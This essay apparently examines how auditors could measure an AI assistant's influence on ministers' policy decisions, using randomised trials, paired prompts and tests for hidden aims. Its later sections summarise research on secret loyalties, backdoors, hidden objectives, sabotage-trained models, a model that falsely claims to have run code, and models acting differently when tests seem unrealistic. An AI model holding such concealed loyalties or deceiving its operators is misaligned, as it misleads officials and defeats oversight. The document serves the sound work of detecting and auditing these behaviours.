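A ministry could divide access to an AI assistant's records when ministers change. On her first day, the new minister should see the assistant's standing instructions, its saved notes and the list of documents it can search, because these will affect the next paper she signs. She has much less need to read the prompts written by the last minister or his special advisers, so the department could let only inspectors read them unless she shows that a live decision depends on them.

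The department would also have to prevent the assistant from searching the sealed log. Otherwise the new minister could ask why the bus grant is set at its current level and get an answer based on her predecessor's private questions, and neither minister would know that the seal had failed.

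## How the influence of an AI adviser can be measured

With a complete log, an auditor could reconstruct how officials wrote the bus grant paper, but would not know what the minister would have decided without the assistant, because nobody can observe both decisions for the same paper. But an auditor can compare many papers that officials wrote with the assistant to many that they wrote without it.

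### Withholding the assistant at random

Suppose a department agrees to a year-long trial. Once officials have settled the subject of a brief, a computer picks at random whether they may use the assistant to write it. Nobody tells the minister which briefs were written with its help. At the end of the year, the auditor compares the minister's decisions on the two sets of briefs. Because the briefs were assigned at random, a difference too large for chance to easily explain was probably caused by the assistant.

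The auditor should record what each decision did, such as whether it renewed a scheme and who gained money from it, because approval rates alone can hide the assistant's influence. Suppose the minister approves 60% of recommendations whether or not the assistant helped write the brief. If 70 of every 100 briefs written with the assistant recommend renewing a scheme, and only 50 of every 100 written without it do, the minister will approve about 42 renewals for every 100 briefs with the assistant and 30 without.

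Governments already run trials that come close to measuring an AI adviser's influence. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* reports that staff with AI tools worked 34% faster than a control group, and that the quality of their work was 17% higher. The large British trial of Copilot tested whether AI made staff more satisfied and saved them effort, according to UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025). Trials on this scale could also measure influence if their organisers recorded what ministers decided.

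A trial can underestimate influence if AI help reaches the briefs meant to be written without it. Officials may copy the structure of last week's AI draft, or open ChatGPT on their own phones. If a quarter of those briefs get help anyway, a true gap of 8 points between the groups would appear as 6. The trial also misses any influence the assistant has over which subjects become briefs, because subjects are chosen before the briefs are randomly assigned.

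### How many briefs a trial needs

Suppose ministers approve 62% of 200 briefs written with the assistant and 54% of 200 written without it. The *standard error* of this 8-point gap, which indicates how much the gap would typically vary by chance if someone repeated the trial, is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 200) ≈ 0.049

or about 4.9 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to 18 points, so the assistant may have raised approvals a lot or even lowered them slightly. If it had no effect, chance would still produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in ten.

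With 200 briefs per group, a trial would detect a real 8-point effect only about 37% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which they call 80% *power*. The number of briefs needed in each group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.54 × 0.46) / 0.08² ≈ 593

where 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms and 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. Smaller effects need far more briefs:

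| Approved without the assistant | Approved with it | Briefs needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 70% | 140 |
| 54% | 62% | 593 |
| 54% | 58% | 2,411 |
| 54% | 56% | 9,698 |

Detecting an 8-point gap requires 1,186 suitable briefs. A minister who decided 400 a year would need about three years to reach that number, more than twice the average stay of recent British secretaries of state. Ten departments with the same workload could together reach it in under four months. Pooling results across departments and leaders also reduces the effect of any one minister who approves nearly everything.

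The computer should still make its random draw separately within each department. Giving the assistant to some whole departments and not others would prevent most leaks, but the trial would need many more briefs because decisions within a department tend to be alike. The number rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of briefs per department and *ρ* measures how alike the decisions are. With 100 briefs per department and a *ρ* of only 0.05, the trial would need about six times as many.

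Pooling results across departments can also hide influence. If the assistant makes renewals more likely in transport and less likely in housing, the average effect could be zero even though the assistant changed many decisions in both departments. An auditor should also publish each department's results, with intervals wide enough to discourage readers from ranking the departments.

### Testing for growth

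A single trial, however large, measures influence at one time. To tell whether influence accumulates, an auditor has to compare the gap under one leader with the gap under the next, which takes even more data. Suppose the gap is 8 points under one minister and 16 under her successor. Detecting that 8-point increase with 80% power would take about 1,186 briefs per group under each minister, or roughly 4,700 in all.

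The gap could also grow for reasons unrelated to turnover. Even under one minister, officials get used to the assistant, suppliers improve it, and AI drafts build up in the document store. It helps if departments adopt the assistant at different dates, in random order, which statisticians call a *stepped-wedge* design. If departments also keep withholding it from some briefs at random, the auditor can compare the gap in a department that adopted it in 2027 with the gap in one that has just adopted it in 2029, under the same government and with the same model.

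*Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2021) recommends always allowing for an effect that changes with length of use, unless there is compelling evidence that the full effect is immediate. Lee (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, showed that analysts who confuse length of use with calendar date can get an estimate with the wrong sign, so they might report that an assistant's influence on renewals was negative when it was positive.

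*Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the average effect over a period from the effect at a particular time. An auditor checking whether influence accumulates needs to measure the effect at several times, because an average of 8 points could come from a steady 8 or from a rise from 2 to 14.

To isolate the effect of turnover, the auditor could compare departments whose minister changed with departments whose minister stayed. If the gap rose from 6 to 11 points where the minister changed, and from 6 to 9 over the same months where the minister stayed, turnover might account for 2 points of the 5-point rise. This comparison is weaker than a random draw because prime ministers have reasons for moving some ministers and keeping others. It is also impossible after an election that replaces every minister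 at once, so mid-term reshuffles and local councils that hold elections in different years would be more useful.

### When a model is replaced

Suppliers replace models every few months, and an auditor can use each replacement as a natural experiment. The auditor compares decisions in the months before and after the change, preferably alongside those of a department that kept the old model. This estimates the influence of one model relative to another, but not the influence of having an assistant at all.

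Most of the assistant's other parts stay in place when the model changes, which makes it easier to tell what is influencing its drafts. If drafts favoured renewal under the old model and stop doing so under the new one, the old model was probably the cause. If they still favour renewal, the cause may be the old papers or the instructions, though the two models could also have the same leaning.

Comparing a department's decisions before and after it replaces a model can mislead, because other things may change at the same time. The Pentagon replaced Claude while the United States was fighting Iran, so a change in the Pentagon's decisions that summer could have had many causes. A department can partly avoid this problem by sending its last 200 requests, with the same documents attached, to both models before it switches. Outside events then cannot explain any difference between the drafts,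 but the test does not measure what officials and ministers would have done with them.

### Officials who change post

Separating a model's effect from a department's resembles a problem economists have studied with human officials. If a public hospital pays too much for paper, the fault could lie with the official who ran the purchase or with the hospital, which may have set awkward terms. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, examined 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. They used the wording of contracts to group nearly identical goods so that they could compare prices for the same thing.

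They could separate the two effects because many officials bought for several organisations. Suppose Anna pays 100 roubles for a box of paper at a hospital and 110 at a school, while Boris pays 90 at the hospital. Anna's two prices suggest that buying for the school adds 10 roubles. The two prices at the hospital suggest that Boris pays 10 less than Anna. If these effects simply add up, Boris would pay 100 at the school. Best and colleagues applied the same reasoning to all the purchases with the equation

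p = Xβ + α + ψ + ε

Here p is the logarithm of the price, so each effect changes the price by a percentage. Xβ covers the item and the circumstances of the purchase, α is the official's effect, ψ is the organisation's effect, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

The data included 65,000 occasions on which an organisation changed officials. When an organisation switched from an official in the quarter who paid the highest prices to one in the quarter who paid the lowest, the prices it paid fell by an average of 18%. Officials were ranked on their purchases for other organisations, so the rankings did not depend on this price change. Prices fell just when the official changed, with no sign of an earlier decline, and rose by a similar amount when organisations switched in the opposite direction. The fall is therefore unlikely to reflect improvements the organisations were already making.

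Officials and organisations together accounted for 39% of the variation in prices, and each accounted for about half of that. So an individual can make a large difference even in an office with its own rules and routines. This is much stronger evidence than the study of congressional staff, where like-minded hiring could also explain the results.

An auditor could use the same equation with models in place of officials and departments in place of organisations, but this works only if departments use different models and change them at different times. Best and colleagues could compare only organisations that shared officials, directly or through a chain of others, and their data fell into 616 separate groups. If every British department used the same model and replaced it on the same day, an auditor would have only one before-and-after comparison.

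Policy decisions also have no measure of quality as clear as the price of paper. A lower price for the same box is better, whereas a lower rate of renewal might be better or worse. The effects of the model and the department may not be additive either, since a model could be biased towards renewal only in departments whose files support it.

### Changing one detail

An auditor can test an assistant more quickly with *paired prompts*, two requests that differ in a single political or commercial detail. One request might describe the minister as Labour and the other as Conservative, or each might name a different company bidding to run the minibuses. The auditor has to send each request many times because a model's drafts vary. If the assistant recommends the bid in 70 of 100 drafts that name one company and 50 of 100 that name the other, the gap is nearly three times its standard error and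 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same procedure can help locate the source of a lean. The auditor removes or replaces one part of the assistant at a time and counts the drafts that recommend renewing the bus grant. The results, again with invented numbers, might be:

| Version of the assistant | Drafts recommending renewal, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| As officials use it | 80 |
| Without the operator's standing instructions | 74 |
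| Without the papers from 2019 | 55 |
| With another developer's model | 78 |

In this example, the old papers contribute most to the lean. They could still be right, because they may contain the best evidence for renewal. Two parts can have the same effect, so removing either one alone changes little. The auditor should also test some versions with two parts removed.

Paired prompts are seriously limited because the auditor must guess which detail matters. A test that varies only the minister's party would not detect a tendency to recommend renewal to every minister. A difference between the drafts may also be legitimate, for example if one party promised in its manifesto to keep the grant. The test cannot establish whether the minister would have followed either draft.

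Models may also behave differently if a request looks like a test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and code to work with. A score for how hard its conversations were to distinguish from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models being tested did not cheat at a significantly different rate, so the added realism made less difference than one might fear, at least for programming tasks. A department should still use its real files for paired prompts, since a bias caused by its old papers would not appear without them.

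### Following the text

If a department has kept every version of a paper, software can match passages in the assistant's draft with passages in the signed document and identify who changed the rest. This is useful for learning how officials work, but the share of the assistant's words that remain is a poor measure of its influence. An official could reverse the assistant's recommendation by changing "renew for one year" to "end on 31 March" while keeping nearly all of its words.

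Using software to match the wording of successive drafts can give a misleading measure of an assistant's influence. It would understate the influence if an official rewrote every sentence but kept the assistant's recommendation, and overstate it if the official supplied the whole argument and asked the assistant only to tidy the prose. It would also miss omissions, such as a failure to mention villages with no other transport. A better procedure would be to list the options, main facts and recommendation in each version and record when each one appeared or disappeared.

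Even then, different text may not lead to different decisions. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) reports such a case. Tracing is therefore most useful alongside a randomised trial. If the trial finds that ministers renew more schemes when officials use the assistant, the auditor can look through the drafts for the option or fact that changed their decisions.

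### Looking for a hidden aim

These methods can detect influence whether or not anyone intended it. But an auditor may also need to know whether someone deliberately made a model favour a person, company or country. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a *secret loyalty* as a model's tendency to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. It also reports that a deployed frontier model consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Such behaviour could arise without anyone planning it.

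*AI Integrity*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes secret loyalties from two simpler problems, systematic ideological bias and *backdoors*, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. It considers ideological bias relatively easy to detect with ordinary tests. Paired prompts could reveal an ideological bias on bus policy, but would probably miss a backdoor unless the auditor included the trigger.

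In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether four teams of auditors could find a model's hidden objective, which was to score well in training even in ways its users would not want. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, reports that the successful teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only ask it questions. One failure is weak evidence that questioning never works, but most outside auditors have no more access than that team did.

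AI auditors have since attempted the same exercise. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that its AI system identified the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when researchers combined the findings of many copies. Searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings were key to success. Anthropic had used this exercise while developing the system, so the success rate might be lower on an unfamiliar model.

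Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI auditor could make ten guesses about each model's behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue.

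That tool did not require access to the model's internal workings, so outside auditors can do more than the 2025 exercise suggested. But its average success rate ranged from 51.3% to 22.2%, depending on how the researchers had prepared the models. One technique, which altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted effort on these false leads.

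Another of the 14 behaviours was scepticism about regulating AI, which appeared when users discussed specific legislation. For one version of this model, ordinary conversation revealed the behaviour in only 1 of 16 attempts, while two of the better tools revealed it in 15. A minister preparing a bill on AI could therefore get slanted advice from a model that had passed a routine check. Auditing would also be harder in practice than in this test, because nobody would tell the auditor that there was something to find.

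*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that auditors who could only question a model rarely detected a loyalty limited to particular circumstances, though they did somewhat better once they knew whom the model favoured. It would therefore make sense to test first for loyalty to those most likely to benefit, including the supplier and the current government.

The newest method, from November 2026, is more promising. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly retrained copies of models on open examples of a suspected behaviour, allowing only a small part of each model to change. Models that already had the behaviour learned to display it more readily than models without it. The researchers tested five pairs of similar models, with a hidden behaviour in one model of each pair. Ten standard questioning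 techniques could not distinguish the models with hidden behaviours from those without, but the retraining test told the two models apart in every pair.

The test also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model, sometimes falsely reports that it has run code. After researchers retrained 5% of the adjustable part, the model showed this behaviour at 64% of the level it reached with full retraining. For two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

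An auditor still has to suspect a particular behaviour and prepare examples of it. Kane and colleagues did not test their method on loyalty to a politician or a country, and they have not yet compared it with others in a realistic audit. But some suppliers let customers retrain models without seeing the weights, so a government might eventually be able to use the method on a model whose developer keeps the weights secret.

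If a randomised trial showed that the assistant's drafts kept steering contracts towards one company, the department would have good reason to act, even before anyone had worked out why. Looking for a hidden aim in the assistant would not settle whether it had changed any decisions. Officials might have removed every slanted sentence that such an aim produced, and the assistant could still be harmful if no hidden aim was found.

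### Who should audit

In 2025 Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It requires American agencies to check the language models they buy and to write two principles into new contracts, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) had issued guidance to its purchasing staff on applying the memorandum.

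Agencies must ask suppliers for documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and known risks. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, including paired prompts on political topics, and for any instructions a reseller has added. Asking for added instructions could reveal that a contractor told the model to follow existing policy. But Vought told agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable, so they will depend heavily on suppliers' own tests. The memorandum exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

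The buyer has a conflict of interest because its political leaders may see a model that agrees with them as neutral. FAI argues that the executive branch has good reason to check models for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but little reason to check for loyalty to itself. The executive branch also has power over AI developers through contracts, export licences for chips and competition law, so developers might adjust their models to please an administration without being asked.

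Developers know their models best and can examine the weights and training data. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's own procedures in which a person working with an AI auditor identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their aims, so this was easier than finding a secret loyalty. A developer also loses sales if it reports a serious fault, and it may itself benefit from a bias in the model's advice. It cannot audit a department's files and instructions if it cannot see how the customer uses the model, as is the case for Anthropic at the Pentagon.

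FAI proposes giving the job to a body that answers to Congress, either a new organisation or part of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. The body would have a legal right to test the models that government offices use, and would report to Congress and, where possible, the public. An earlier version of the proposal, in Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman's *Conflict of interest*, suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on science and technology.

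Such a body would depend less on the president, but the party that controls Congress could still influence its budget and what it investigated. That party would have little reason to expose a bias in its favour, particularly if it also held the presidency. FAI acknowledges that people given access to test a model can use that access to shape it, and this would apply to a legislature's auditors too. FAI also suggests that regular audits would let a developer truthfully tell officials that nobody could insert a backdoor without detection, but the results from AuditBench do not support that much confidence.

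Independent researchers could start immediately by testing the commercial models that many officials use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outsiders often observe real behaviour that does not appear in a developer's controlled tests. But they may need the developer's permission, money or technical help, and a dramatic finding will bring them more attention than a reassuring one. Many are not fully independent. Anthropic employees helped write AuditBench, and the team behind the retraining test included people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outsiders also cannot test the version that searches a department's files unless the department cooperates.

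An auditor outside the executive is also better placed to measure accumulation consistently across changes of government. The work could take ten years, and successive governments may disagree about what counts as bias. If each one changes the test, nobody will be able to tell whether the assistant's influence grew or the definition changed. An audit office that answers to the legislature could keep counting the same things whichever party was in power, such as how often ministers renewed a scheme with and without the assistant's help. It would also have to keep its own AI tools from affecting the result, for example by rerunning a sample of old cases whenever it replaced the model it used for auditing.
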